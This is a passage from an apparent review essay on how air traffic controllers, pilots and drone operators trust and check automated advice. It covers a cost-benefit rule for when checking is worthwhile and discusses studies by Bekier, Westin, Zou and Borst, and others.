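This is close to the controllers' own explanation, as in the remark about having been caught out before, and Lee's experiments support it. When the automation in the simulated plant developed a fault, the fault affected people's trust over several trials. In another experiment, people monitored the automation more often when they did not trust it.

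Checking more often does not necessarily mean checking well, however. Lee also analysed the order in which people consulted different pieces of information, and found that certain patterns were associated with poor performance. Skitka's students followed most of their aid's wrong instructions, even though they knew it made mistakes and had accurate gauges in front of them. They estimated that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%.

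Knowing only that a tool makes errors therefore seems to be of limited use. The controllers in Procter and Rouncefield's study claim to know where it makes them. If they are right, this may be the most important difference between them and the students.

### When a check is worth its cost

Checking takes time that a controller could spend on other aircraft, so more checking is not always better. A simple rule with invented numbers illustrates what the decision to check depends on, though controllers presumably don't do this arithmetic at the console.

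Let p be the chance that the tool is wrong in a particular case, q the chance that a check would catch the error, L the loss if the error gets through, and c the cost of checking, in the same units as L. If the controller does not check, her expected loss is p × L. If she does, she pays c, and she still suffers the loss whenever the tool is wrong and the check fails. That comes to c + p × (1 − q) × L. Subtracting one from the other, she should check when

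p × q × L > c

Take L = 10,000 and c = 20.

| Case | p | q | p × q × L | Check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallible tool, good check | 0.01 | 0.9 | 90 | Yes |
| Reliable tool, good check | 0.001 | 0.9 | 9 | No |
| Fallible tool, poor check | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 | No |

Checking is more worthwhile for people who are good at it. With q at 0.9, a check is worthwhile if the tool is wrong more than about once in 450 cases, but with q at 0.1 the tool has to be wrong more than once in 50. A person who is bad at spotting the tool's errors gains little by looking for them, and may be sensible to spend the time on something else.

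All four explanations for close checking fit into the rule. Being able to do the task by hand raises q. Evidence on the screen and having already thought about the two aircraft while planning both raise q and lower c. Accountability adds the controller's own stake to L. Having seen the tool fail raises her estimate of p. So controllers might check more than other operators because their work makes checks easy and effective, even if they are no more sceptical by temperament. On this reasoning, the difference should shrink or disappear when controllers use a system they cannot check.

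#### Why it helps to know the weak spots

The rule uses the value of p for the particular case, so an average can mislead. Suppose a tool produces 10,000 outputs, of which 10 are wrong. The average p is 0.001, and a controller who knows only this should never check. But suppose 8 of the 10 errors fall among 500 outputs about climbing aircraft. For those outputs, p is 0.016 and p × q × L is 144, well above the threshold for checking. For the other 9,500, p × q × L is about 2.

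A controller who knows about the weak spot checks only the 500 climbs. This costs 10,000 in total and catches 7.2 errors on average, which saves 72,000. Checking everything would cost 200,000 and save 90,000. These figures support using trust contours, provided the contours are accurate. If she checks the wrong 500 outputs, the cost is the same and she catches almost no errors.

#### Alerts and silence

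The rule's result also differs between an alert and an empty display. About 20 of the invented tool's 29 alerts were false, so p is about 0.68 for an alert. Following a false alert usually causes only an unnecessary turn, so we can set L at just 100. Then p × q × L is about 61, so the controller should check the alert before acting.

For the roughly 971 pairs without an alert, the tool missed an average of 0.5 conflicts, so p is about 0.0005. Even with L at 10,000, the product is about 5, so the controller should accept the lack of an alert without checking. By this arithmetic, she can reasonably question alerts closely and trust the tool when it gives none.

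It supports her only if L is right, however. If the loss from a missed conflict is 100,000 instead of 10,000, the product for a silent display rises to about 46 and she should check. Nobody can estimate the loss from a mid-air collision, or the chance that a missed conflict ends in one, to within a factor of ten. The rule is therefore useful for deciding which checks to do first, but unreliable for deciding whether the lowest-priority ones are worth doing.

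#### What happens when the tool gets better

High reliability leads controllers to check less. Suppose engineers improve a tool until it is wrong once in 1,000 cases instead of once in 100, and the controller, who used to check every output, stops checking. On the numbers in the table, she is right to stop. In 10,000 outputs, the old tool made 100 errors and she caught 90, so 10 got through. The new tool makes 10 errors and she catches none, so 10 still get through.

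The better tool has only saved the controller effort, and the traffic is no safer than before. Had she gone on checking, only one error would have got through. A controller following the rule will not provide that extra safety unprompted, so an air traffic service that wants it has to make checks take less effort or value errors at more than 10,000.

*A SAMPLING MODEL TO ASCERTAIN AUTOMATION-INDUCED COMPLACENCY IN MULTI-TASK ENVIRONMENTS* uses a more elaborate model, of a simulated flight in which one of several tasks is automated. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention. The best pattern of looking is the same however reliable the automation is, which is hard to reconcile with the simple rule, in which reliability matters a great deal. When the researchers applied the model to earlier experimental data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation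 monitored in a way that carried a higher penalty. Whether rare checks count as complacent can therefore depend on the penalties a model assigns to looking and to missing something.

The simple rule also wrongly treats q as fixed. A controller needs practice at finding conflicts to stay good at it. Procter and Rouncefield consider a future in which an agent controls the sector and the controller only supervises, stepping in when she disagrees with its proposals. They note that other researchers have warned that people in such a role would lose skills they no longer practise. To counter this, they suggest rotating controllers between roles, continuing hands-on control, and training people in an agent's methods and limits.

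If such a controller's q fell from 0.9 to 0.1, she would have trouble noticing, because with a tool that is wrong once in 1,000 cases, she could go through hundreds of outputs without getting an error to test herself on.

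## What controllers say about automation and how they judge its advice

Procter and Rouncefield spoke with only a dozen controllers, but other researchers have asked larger numbers what they think of automation. The answers mix two kinds of objection. Controllers may doubt that a tool is accurate, which gives them a reason to check it. Or they may think it accurate enough but not want it, because it would take over work they enjoy or leave them with little to do except watch a screen. The second kind of objection is not evidence that controllers check the tool's advice.

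### Where acceptance turns to rejection

Bekier (2013), in *Automation acceptance in air traffic management*, looked for the level of automation at which controllers stop accepting it. He found this "tipping point" where the software takes the decision away from the controller. Svensson and Peukert (2022), in *User Experiences and Expectations Towards Automation and Safety in Air Traffic Control*, summarise this research as showing that controllers were content with tools that organise the information for a decision, but few approved of tools that took the decision away from them.

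That puts the tipping point somewhere above level 5 on the National Research Council's scale, whereas a conflict-detection tool is at level 1. A controller who would refuse to work with software that issues clearances may be happy to use software that warns her about IVB995.

Bekier also tried to predict which controllers would be more willing to accept automation. Trust and job satisfaction, which earlier research had linked to acceptance, together explained only 4 to 7% of the variation in willingness. One likely reason is that willingness depends on what the tool is for, which a general measure of trust does not capture.

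People outside the profession are also reluctant to give up decisions. When Bekier repeated the exercise with them, their tipping point came at the same level as controllers'. Bekier and Molesworth (2017), in *Altering user' acceptance of automation through prior automation exposure*, trained 40 people on a computer-based air traffic control programme and gave them two exercises, one with automated help and one without. After working with the automation, participants were less willing to accept high levels of it, so at least some of their reluctance came from using it.

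For *Why Air Traffic Controllers Accept or Refuse Automated Technology* (2011), Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson interviewed 20 controllers from one central European provider, for about half an hour each, to find out what else might matter to them. They asked six open questions and counted the words and phrases in the answers, so their percentages are shares of remarks, not of people. Of 39 remarks about the motivating parts of the job, 15 were about radar work, including 6 about detecting and resolving conflicts. The most common dislike was having no traffic, which accounted for 9 of 24 remarks.

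Controllers complained about their existing tools' ease of use and fitness for purpose more than their accuracy. Of 31 remarks about the worst features, 14 concerned ease of use, 11 concerned whether the tool served its purpose, and 6 concerned quality, which included inaccuracy and false alarms. When Bekier and colleagues asked what features controllers would insist on in a new system, ease of use again came first, with 27 of 51 remarks, while quality had 13. They suggest that controllers almost take reliability and accuracy for granted. That would be surprising, given the profession's reputation for suspicion.

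The last question was whether the core tasks could "today be performed by automation in a way that is superior" to human performance. All 20 controllers said no. Bekier and colleagues concede that the question was leading, so the unanimous answer may not show distrust of automation. The question also referred to whatever task the controller had earlier named as most important, usually separation or safety as a whole. A controller could trust a conflict-detection tool completely and still answer no, because finding conflicts is only part of keeping aircraft apart.

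The interviews suggest that controllers would like software to take the boring tasks and leave them the interesting ones, including conflict detection and resolution, which is a problem for designers. The interviewees were 20 volunteers from a single provider, so the exact percentages mean little, but the preference is clear enough and has nothing to do with whether the software works.

### Doubts about accuracy and worries about the job

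Both objections appear in Svensson and Peukert's Swedish research, which combined a questionnaire answered by 113 licensed controllers with nine workshops attended by 35. In the questionnaire, controllers rated current systems and the ones they expected in future on scales from 1 to 5. On average, they expected more automation, a higher workload, less safety and poorer situation awareness, meaning the controller's grasp of what the traffic is doing and is about to do.

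Svensson and Peukert tested each change by comparing every controller's two ratings. Dividing their test statistics by the square root of the sample size gives the average change as a multiple of the spread in individual changes. It comes to about 1.5 for situation awareness, 1.1 for safety and 0.5 for workload. So controllers were more united in expecting to lose track of the traffic than in expecting extra work. (The statistic for situation awareness has the sign of an increase, but the text and the chart's caption both describe a decrease.)

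These are forecasts about a whole future system, from people with an average of 21 years in the job. They are weak evidence of how much the same people trust the conflict-detection tool they have now. Such forecasts also seem to depend on what people assume. According to the abstract of Svensson, Lundberg and colleagues (2021), *Automation, teamwork, and the feared loss of safety*, controllers in an earlier questionnaire believed that safety would increase with automation, as long as it worked as expected. Svensson and Peukert cite the same study as showing that controllers expected safety to fall. The condition that automation works as expected may explain the difference, since a controller can think it would make flying safer if it worked and also doubt that it will work.

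In the written comments and workshops, controllers were fairly positive about existing tools. They said medium-term conflict detection and short-term conflict alert helped them find conflicts and saved time for other work. Their doubts about accuracy concerned false alerts, which were sometimes so frequent that they "numb" the controller, and the data link that carries text messages to pilots, which worked only some of the time. One workshop participant said of the automation, "It seems to work, but in reality, we make it work".

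Controllers also worried about how automation would change their job. They feared becoming a backup who, when the system failed, would have to take over busy traffic they had not been following. In the earlier questionnaire they also feared losing their skills. More accurate software would address the first set of complaints but could make these worries worse, because controllers would step in less often. A provider that is told only that controllers don't trust automation might spend its money on accuracy and still face objections.

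Controllers also told Svensson and Peukert that they often double-check information from the system, which adds to their workload. This directly supports the idea that controllers scrutinise their tools. Another common theme was the risk of trusting the system too much, and one controller wrote that it was "easy to get 'blind'". Svensson and Peukert do not report how many controllers raised either point. The two points are compatible because controllers check selectively.

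For *The Influence Automation is having on Air Traffic Control*, Pybus (2022) interviewed controllers at NATS in Britain about Time Based Separation, a system that spaces arriving aircraft by time instead of distance. He had them choose words on cards to describe how they felt about its influence on their role, and concluded that anyone introducing such a system should try to understand how it affects its users emotionally. Pybus was a manager at NATS, which sponsored the research, so some controllers may have been guarded with him. Time Based Separation does not detect conflicts, and controllers had to use it, so their feelings about it are a poor guide to how closely they check warnings.

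### Asking controllers about AI

More recent surveys cover artificial intelligence, often without reference to a particular tool. For *Cleared for Takeoff*, Schon, Bruder and colleagues (2025) surveyed 83 controllers online and built a statistical model of their intention to use AI. Emotion and trust in the technology both significantly influenced that intention. Perceived transparency, meaning how understandable the technology seemed, influenced it indirectly, through trust.

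Schon and colleagues' model explains 78.5% of the variation in intention, while Bekier's predictors explained 4 to 7% of the variation in willingness. Predicting a controller's intention from the model gives a typical error less than half as large as guessing the average for everyone. The two surveys used different predictors and asked about different things, so the gap between these figures is not evidence that trust became far more important in the years between them. A controller who dislikes the idea of AI is also likely to report low trust, unpleasant emotions and no intention of using it, all in the same sitting. That agreement between her answers counts as explained variation, whichever attitude came first. Schon and colleagues also asked about intentions and did not measure reliance.

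Controllers may not all have the same thing in mind when they answer such questions. Hendrikse's thesis at the University of Cape Town, *The impact of air traffic management automation on the human performance* of controllers in aviation law, included a qualitative survey of controllers. UCT News' *UCT study highlights aviation legislation gaps that could impact flight safety* (2025) reports that the controllers did not know how air traffic management already uses AI and doubted it could ever completely take over their decisions. The research also highlighted complacency and over-reliance as problems. If controllers do not know which of their present tools contain AI, their answers about AI may describe something they have imagined or seen in the news rather than the tools they rely on every day.

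The European Union Aviation Safety Agency asked aviation professionals in general, not only controllers, about eight hypothetical uses of AI, including maintenance, crew rostering and speech recognition. The agency's report, *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025), found that two thirds of them did not accept at least one of the eight. Because respondents had eight chances to object, this figure can be high even if most of them accept each use. If they accepted each one with a probability of 87%, independently of the others, two thirds would still reject at least one. The result is therefore compatible with a trade magazine's headline about the same survey, *Aviation industry cautiously optimistic about AI, finds EASA survey*.

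Berlenga sorts the reasons people gave for rejecting a case into doubts about how well the systems perform, effects on the people who use them (such as threats to their profession and uncertainty about who is accountable), and risks to aviation safety. The Swedish controllers also distinguished between how accurate the machine is and how it affects the people using it.

### Controllers offered their own solutions

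A questionnaire cannot show whether a controller who says she dislikes machine advice would reject it even when it was good. To test this, researchers need advice that the controller ought to like. Westin and his colleagues developed a way to produce such advice in a European project called MUFASA, as described in *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017).

Sixteen experienced controllers first handled simulated traffic without advice. Unknown to them, the same conflict came up four times. The researchers studied how each controller had solved it and scripted that solution as a resolution advisory. In a later session, each controller met the conflict again and received either an advisory in her own style or a colleague's contrasting solution, which was also safe and workable. The researchers used no algorithm to solve conflicts, but the controllers believed that both kinds of advisory came from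 automation.

Westin uses the term "strategic conformance" for the match between the advice and the controller's own way of solving the problem. The design isolates this match because a controller had devised every solution, whereas a real algorithm's solutions might differ from a controller's in quality as well as style. The researchers also varied the difficulty of the traffic and the authority of the software. In some runs the software acted only with the controller's consent, and in others it acted unless she objected.

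Controllers accepted advice in their own style more often than advice in a colleague's style, agreed with it more strongly and responded to it faster. They still rejected advice in their own style in 25% of cases.

The experiment could not establish that prejudice against machines led controllers to reject their own solutions, because nobody received the same advice labelled as coming from a human. Controllers might have turned down a quarter of their own solutions from a colleague too. The solutions were also only approximately their own, since some advisories were exact copies and others were averages of what the controller had done over the four attempts.

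The simulation also differed from current work in ways that affect what counts as a good solution. Controllers could solve conflicts only in the horizontal plane, so they could not stop IVB995's climb at FL 340 to keep it below DJK0905, although controllers routinely stop climbs in current work. They also had a futuristic aid, the Solution Space Diagram, which appears around a selected aircraft and marks the headings and speeds that would bring it too close to others. With this diagram, a controller might see a better solution than the one she had used before.

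### Testing three explanations for the rejections

Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015), in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, investigated the puzzle with 14 Swedish controllers. They considered three explanations: the controllers were biased against machine advice, the display did not let them understand the advice, or they did not solve conflicts consistently enough for an old solution to count as their own.

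The procedure took three weeks. In the first week, participants handled traffic by hand and faced the same conflict four times, with other scenarios mixed in to hide the repetition. In this conflict, two aircraft were on perpendicular tracks at the same level, and participants could change only their headings and speeds. In the second week, three researchers turned the recordings into personal advisories. In the third week, participants faced the conflict again with an advisory on the screen, which they could accept or reject in favor of another solution.

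Before the advice began, the researchers told participants that an advisory would always solve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way. Participants therefore had no need to check that the advice was safe, and could reasonably accept it without much thought. The study provides evidence about which solutions controllers prefer, and perhaps about prejudice, but it did not test whether they would catch bad advice, because every advisory solved the conflict.

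#### Bias against machines

Source bias means judging the same advice differently depending on whether it seems to come from a person or a machine. In the earlier studies that Westin and colleagues reviewed, people tended to start with more trust in automation than in a human adviser, but they were less forgiving of its mistakes.

Five experienced controllers took part in this test. The researchers told them that an air traffic controller had made all the advisories in one run and that automation had generated them in the other. They gave as little further detail as possible, so that nobody would picture a particular expert or computer. Each controller received two advisories in each run, and together they accepted 19 of the 20.

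With only one rejection, Westin and colleagues had nothing to compare and rightly did not run a statistical test. But the result does not show that controllers are unbiased. If controllers had a considerable bias, rejecting 5% of advisories from humans and 20% from machines, a study with ten advisories of each kind, treated as independent, would still produce at most one rejection about a quarter of the time.

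The questionnaire answers hint slightly at a bias against the automation. When participants marked their opinions on a line, they rated the human's solutions as 6.6% safer, 8.6% more efficient and 19% closer to what they would have done themselves. They rated the automation as 10.8% riskier. The solutions were identical in both runs, so any real difference must have come from the label. But most of the data from this test cover only four people, because a technical fault lost part of the fifth person's. Another set of questions about trust showed no such pattern. Participants generally agreed that the advice was reliable and trustworthy, whether it was labelled as coming from the human or the automation.

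Two participants agreed with the statement that they had accepted advisories they disagreed with, and a participant commented that there was "no reason to distrust them". Westin and colleagues suspect that the experienced controllers accepted every advisory. They mention an earlier study in which some students did much the same with a diagnostic aid that was wrong 20% of the time, perhaps to learn how reliable it was. But the controllers generally gave high ratings of agreement, which doesn't fit well with the idea that they were accepting advice they disliked.

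#### The display

Nine trainees who had finished a year of basic training and were just starting on-the-job training tested the second explanation. They used two versions of the Solution Space Diagram. One marked the headings blocked at the aircraft's current speed, and the trainee had to scroll to see those blocked at other speeds. The other covered the whole range of speeds at once and showed a triangular no-go area for each nearby aircraft. The trainee could work out where that aircraft was from the triangle's shape.

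The trainees strongly preferred the triangles for understanding the reasons behind a solution, though they found them more cluttered. But the display made no difference to how many advisories they accepted. They accepted 14 of the 18 advisories in their own style and 12 of the 18 in a colleague's, or 26 of 36 overall. Acceptance was also higher for own-style advisories in the original experiment, but the difference here is only two advisories and is far from statistically significant.

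Westin and colleagues suggest that the triangles may have failed to matter because they gave the trainee a better picture of the traffic without explaining why the software had suggested one solution over another. Westin later noticed that the display may also have upset the comparison. Trainees using the triangles used speed changes somewhat more, but the researchers had based all the "own" solutions on what trainees did with the simpler display. An "own" solution may therefore not have matched what the same trainee would typically do with the triangles.

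#### Inconsistency

The third explanation has the best support. A controller who solves the same conflict differently on different days may reject a solution she used last month only because she now prefers another.

Whether the 14 participants were consistent depended on what the researchers compared across the four attempts.

| What had to stay the same | Consistent participants |
|---|---|
| Which aircraft received the instruction | 6 of 14 |
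| Direction of the turn, whichever aircraft turned | 8 of 14 (7 right, 1 left) |
| Which of the two aircraft passed behind the other | 8 of 14 |
| Whether the aircraft moved first passed behind or in front | 11 of 14 (7 behind, 4 in front) |

All of the experienced controllers were consistent on the last measure, although they disagreed with each other about whether to go behind or in front. Four participants also tended to move both aircraft a little instead of one a lot. When Westin later analysed the solutions from all the simulations together, he again found that controllers were consistent about the broad plan but not about details such as whether to turn left or right, or by how many degrees.

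An advisory has to specify details, such as which aircraft to move, even when the controller has no preference. Suppose a controller always sends one aircraft behind the other, but does not mind which one she moves. An advisory that copies her choice of aircraft from last time may look wrong to her today, even though it follows her usual method. Westin and colleagues accept that the original experiment may have used the wrong definition of a controller's style, in which case some of the solutions that controllers rejected did not reflect their own style.

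Inconsistency alone probably doesn't explain the whole 25% rejection rate. If a controller's preference had changed in a quarter of cases since the recording, and she rejected half of all workable solutions that differed from her current preference, inconsistency would lead to rejections in only 12.5% of cases. To reach 25%, she would have to reject every solution that differed from her preference, or her preference would have to differ from the advisory half the time. Rejecting every different solution seems unlikely, since the trainees accepted two thirds of their colleagues' solutions. Her preference would plausibly differ half the time only if the advisories often missed what mattered to her.

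In practice, seven participants consistently sent aircraft A behind aircraft B. When the researchers asked in the follow-up how they would prefer to solve the conflict, nobody chose that solution, and four said they would send B behind A. Controllers' ratings of their own consistency were more accurate, correlating moderately with how consistently they had moved the first aircraft behind or in front. Still, if controllers can misdescribe a solution they have just used four times, their survey answers about how often they check a tool may also be inaccurate.

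### Are controllers generally critical of automation?

Zou and Borst cite "Westin et al. 2015" for the view that controllers are generally critical of automation. The citation could refer to either of two works by the same team, the follow-up or *Strategic conformance: Overcoming acceptance issues of decision aiding automation?*, an article that was in press with an IEEE journal when the follow-up appeared. Westin and colleagues say that in this article they use earlier research to argue that automation should match people's own ways of solving problems. They may well discuss controllers' resistance to automation there, but their purpose is to propose a remedy, not to measure how common the resistance is.

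The follow-up doesn't support such a general claim. Its experienced controllers accepted 95% of the advice and mostly described it as trustworthy, while its trainees accepted 72%. The study was prompted by an earlier experiment in which controllers rejected 25% of the advice they believed a machine had produced, but that means they accepted 75%. The surveys are better evidence that controllers are critical of automation, though they support a narrower claim. Controllers object to losing decisions to automation, expect more of it to make them less aware of the traffic, and complain about false alerts, but they welcome the conflict-detection tools they already have.

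### The risk in advice that feels familiar

Westin and colleagues think that matching advice to the controller could help most when a new system arrives. A controller may not trust a tool until she has used it, and may not use it until she trusts it. Their suggestion is to begin with advice in her own style and gradually introduce other solutions as her trust grows, so that the tool eventually teaches her better ones. (In MAHALO, a later project that tried personalised advice, CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems* reports that controllers were still reluctant to act on the system's outputs without first inspecting them.)

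Advice that matches a controller's own way of solving conflicts is more likely to be accepted, whether or not it is good. Westin warns that such systems can influence trust independently of how well they perform. Suppose a controller habitually turns aircraft to the right and tends to forget a block of military airspace on that side. Software that has learned from her will propose the same turn and overlook the same airspace. Because the proposal matches what she would have done, she will have no reason to check for the airspace. A colleague's solution would have struck her as odd, and she might have looked more closely at the map.

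## Controllers compared with drone operators, pilots and others

Controllers' complaints about automation set them apart only if people in other jobs complain less, and few researchers have asked both groups the same questions. The idea that controllers "audit" automation more than other operators do comes from a study in which 24 people answered a questionnaire about a hypothetical system for managing drone traffic.

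### Twenty things to know about a drone's route

Drones near an airport may cross the paths of aircraft that are landing or taking off, and there may be far too many for people to direct one by one. Planners therefore expect software to choose the routes while a person supervises. The supervisor might be a controller or someone who knows drones, so Zou and Borst (2026), in *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency*, asked both groups what they would need to see. Zou and Borst had already published part of the results, on how participants rated written descriptions of the information, in *Investigating Transparency Needs for Supervising Unmanned Air Traffic Management Systems* (2023).

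The software in the study divides the airspace into a grid. It builds and scores many partial routes across the grid until it finds the quickest route that keeps clear of crewed aircraft. The taxonomy arranges information about this process in seven categories, starting with the route itself and going deeper into the algorithm. In one example from the questionnaire, a drone is carrying medical supplies from a hospital in Rotterdam to one in Delft while a crewed aircraft is about to land.

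| Category | What the supervisor of the medical drone would see | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Solution | The old route and the new one, with each planned turn or change of height | 2 |
| Purpose | The algorithm's goal, such as the quickest route without a conflict | 1 |
| Expected outcomes | Where, when and how closely the drone and the aircraft would pass, and the probability of a loss of separation, on each route | 8 |
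| Domain constraints | The separation minimum, the range the battery allows, the approved flying area and the wind | 4 |
| Explored solutions | The grid, the points the algorithm tried and the partial routes it built | 3 |
| Cost values | The cost of each route the algorithm tried | 1 |
| Computational process | An animation of the search | 1 |

The first three categories cover operational transparency, meaning information about the situation, the proposed solution and its expected outcome. The last three cover engineering transparency, meaning information about how the algorithm reached its result. Domain constraints count as both, because the drone's battery range limits both where it can go and where the algorithm searches.

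Twelve of the participants were licensed controllers, including some from Rotterdam and Shanghai. The other twelve were drone experts, among them company pilots and engineers from Delft University of Technology, where Zou and Borst work. The researchers counted one participant, who did both jobs, as a controller.

Participants considered three scenarios. In the simple one, the software reroutes the medical drone, and the questionnaire prompts participants to wonder why it chose that route instead of the one they might expect. In the failure scenario, the software cannot find a safe route. In the complex scenario, several drones on different missions cross the approach to the runway. For each scenario, participants rated how useful each kind of information would be, from 0 ("not at all useful") to 4 ("extremely useful"). They then rated 14 pictures of how a display might present the information,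 but only for the simple and complex scenarios.

### What the two groups wanted to see

Both groups clearly preferred operational information. At least ten of the twelve controllers did, as did at least nine of the twelve drone experts, and one other drone expert had no preference. These minimums are inferred from the statistical test, which ranks participants by the gap between their average ratings for the two types of information. The ranks of twelve people add up to 78, and the controllers who preferred operational information account for 74 of that total. The remaining 4 can belong to at most two people, because the three lowest ranks add up to 6. The same reasoning gives the minimum for the drone experts.

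One controller wanted to know why the software had chosen a route and what the route's disadvantages were, but added, "I don't think how it finds this route is useful". Participants were more interested in the algorithm's workings when it failed, because they would want to know what had gone wrong. They were less interested when the scenario was complex, and several comments mentioned having too much to look at. The questionnaire may have encouraged this, because it described the complex scenario as one where "information overload" might affect what participants needed.

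The tests found no significant difference between controllers and drone experts. In 2023, Zou and Borst took this to suggest that one design could suit everybody, but the study was too small to support that conclusion. With twelve people in each group, a test would detect a moderate difference between the two professions (half a standard deviation) only about one time in five.

The professions also differed in smaller ways, though any of these differences could be due to chance. Drone experts liked to see the probability of a loss of separation, while a controller objected that "ATC does not control considering probability". Controllers cared more about where the aircraft would come close and how close they would get. When participants sorted the twenty items into groups, the professions agreed about almost everything, but controllers put the separation minimum with the expected outcomes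 and drone experts put it with the constraints. Controllers seem to have thought of the minimum as something to compare the outcome with, which is a simple form of checking.

Controllers also disagreed with one another more and used the ends of the scale more often, so their average depends heavily on which twelve volunteered.

### The auditing explanation

After participants had seen the pictures, controllers rated engineering information higher than drone experts did in the complex scenario. Zou and Borst suggest "one possible reason" is that controllers are generally more critical of automation and may want as much information as possible to audit it. They suggest that drone experts are more familiar with automation and may be more willing to accept it.

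The researchers came up with this explanation after seeing the results. The questionnaire allowed dozens of comparisons between the groups, across items, scenarios and the two rounds of ratings, so a few noticeable gaps were likely even if the professions wanted the same things. The evidence for the explanation is also thin. The researchers support the claim that controllers are critical by citing work by Westin and colleagues, which did not measure how common that attitude is. Their evidence that drone experts trust readily comes from one participant, who expected to trust the system once it was fully operational.

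In the first round, which used written descriptions, controllers rated engineering information significantly lower in the complex scenario than in the failure scenario. This counts against a habit of auditing, which should have shown up in that round too. After seeing the pictures, controllers found the information more useful in the complex scenario than they had expected, and drone experts found it less useful than they had expected.

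Zou and Borst offer another explanation for this change that doesn't depend on a difference in trust. Controllers are used to reading crowded radar displays, so they may have thought the pictures would fit on one screen without too much overlap, while drone experts may have worried about clutter. If this is right, the gap reflects how comfortable people are with a busy display.

The way Zou and Borst calculated the averages makes the gap harder to interpret. They included the four domain constraints in both types of transparency, so nearly half of the nine items in the engineering average are constraints such as wind and battery range. Controllers' engineering average could be higher because they care more about the separation minimum, even if they have no extra interest in the algorithm.

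However, when Zou and Borst asked when the display should show each item, more than a quarter of the controllers (at least four of the twelve) chose never to show the algorithm's inner workings. Drone experts preferred to keep the option of seeing more, and someone who wants to audit the software would presumably want that option too.

Wanting to see the algorithm's workings is also probably not a good sign of scrutiny. An animation of the search comes from the same software as the route, so it cannot be an independent check. If the software has the wrong position for the landing aircraft, the animation will show a correct search around the wrong position. A supervisor would do better to compare the route with the radar. The participant who described auditing most clearly was a drone expert, who wanted "objective metrics from which I can verify the soundness of the proposals" and did not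 want to be bothered with how the search worked.

The study's participants did not supervise any traffic. They rated information for a system they had never used, and had no chance to accept or catch a bad route. The auditing explanation may still be correct, but this study provides little evidence for it.

### Pilots who know automation well and still distrust it

If familiarity with automation made people accept it, airline pilots should be among the most accepting. In *Trust but Verify*, Bhana (2010) surveyed 273 pilots at a major airline who were experienced in highly automated aircraft. More than three quarters had flown their current aircraft type for over two years.

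Many of the pilots' comments resembled those of Procter and Rouncefield's controllers. One pilot described watching the automation "like a bad copilot" whenever it changed modes, a known source of errors. Others said they read each change aloud or compared the computer's fuel and timing figures with their own. Like a controller who is wary of climbing aircraft, these pilots had learned where the automation was likely to go wrong. Many said they had developed these habits independently of their training.

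Bhana also found that 85.3% of the pilots flew by hand as much as weather and fatigue allowed, while only 6.2% turned the automation on as soon as they could after take-off. But flying by hand differs from checking the automation, and pilots had other reasons for it, such as keeping up their skills. Only some of the pilots wrote comments. About 16% of the 105 answers to the question about automation in general raised the issue of trust.

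Pilots may also make their own habits sound better than they are. A pilot who examined other pilots for the airline told Bhana that most of those he flew with did not back up the automation with raw data.

Simulator trials support his view. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes pilots flying simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During preparation, the experimenters reminded them that five other indicators would help show whether an engine was on fire. When the alerting system then gave a false fire warning, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine.

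These pilots made an error of commission despite their professional training and other indicators they could have checked quickly. Acting fast on a fire warning is understandable, because ignoring a real fire could be disastrous.

In an experiment on automation bias in computerised cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots explaining their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. A pilot who makes this mistake could sincerely report that she had checked. The same could happen to a controller, so what pilots and controllers say about their own scrutiny may be unreliable.

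### Attitudes that belong to a profession

Pilots may also repeat what other pilots say. *Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation*, an undated draft on two American airlines, gives some evidence of this. In interviews at one airline, pilots who were about to start flying the highly automated Airbus A320 expressed the same sorts of concerns whether or not they had flown automated aircraft before.

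The researchers concluded that pilots share a set of beliefs about automation, which they can draw on even if they have no experience of automation. For instance, a pilot may reason that automation leaves her little to do, so her skills will fade. The researchers used these beliefs to predict how 562 Boeing 757 and 767 pilots at the other airline had responded to statements about automation. For each of ten statements, they predicted whether opinion would cluster around one answer or split into two camps, and they were right about nine. They had already looked through the survey data when they made the predictions, which makes their accuracy less impressive.

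The interviews still don't fit the auditing explanation well, because pilots with experience of automation were no less concerned than pilots without it. They also suggest how controllers could have gained a reputation for distrusting automation. If new controllers learn from their colleagues that a good controller never trusts the computer, they will say so in surveys, regardless of how they use it at the console.

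A US Army laboratory found that what people say about trust can be a poor guide to what they do. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 military aviators carry out several simulated flight tasks at once, with automation that was either 70% or 90% reliable. The aviators could switch the automation on themselves or follow a prompt to use it.

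Neither the 17 participants' general tendency to trust automation nor their trust in this system predicted how much they used it. They were more likely to follow a prompt when their workload was high, and more likely to turn on the automation themselves in tasks that kept changing, such as tracking a target. A study this small could easily have missed a modest link between trust and use. Even so, it shows how two groups with the same attitudes could behave differently because one is busier.

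*Assessing professional cultural differences between airline pilots and air traffic controllers* describes a survey of 21 pilots and 13 controllers from the same national culture. The survey found that their professional and organisational experience affected how concerned they were about using automation. Keeping nationality constant is a strength, because national culture also affects attitudes at work. But pilots and controllers use different automation, so a difference in concern could come from the tools as well as the profession.

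Pilots and controllers also vary within their own professions. *Understanding aviation operators' variability in advanced systems* (Papanikou, Kale and colleagues, 2021) used interviews and a questionnaire with both groups and found a gap between older and newer generations. If the controllers in a study are mostly older than the comparison group, an effect of generation could be mistaken for an effect of profession.

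### Drone operators who have also flown

A University of Southampton survey comes closer to isolating the effect of a person's background, because all 38 participants operated drones. In *Exploring the relationship between operator experience, propensity to trust automation, and the perceived trustworthiness of drones*, Grindley, Cherrett and colleagues (2026) compared operators who had flown crewed aircraft for at least 100 hours with operators who had flown them less or not at all.

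The two groups were equally inclined to trust automation in general, but those with more experience in crewed aircraft rated drone systems as significantly less trustworthy. A general distrust of automation is therefore unlikely to explain their lower ratings.

This is probably the best support for part of what Zou and Borst suggested. Drone operators with experience of crewed aviation, which controllers also have in their own way, seem to be more critical of drone systems, plausibly because they judge a drone against a higher standard of reliability. The difference could also arise because they were older or operated different drones. As in the Delft study, the researchers measured opinions, and an operator who gives a drone a low rating may not check it more often.

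### Rail signallers at work

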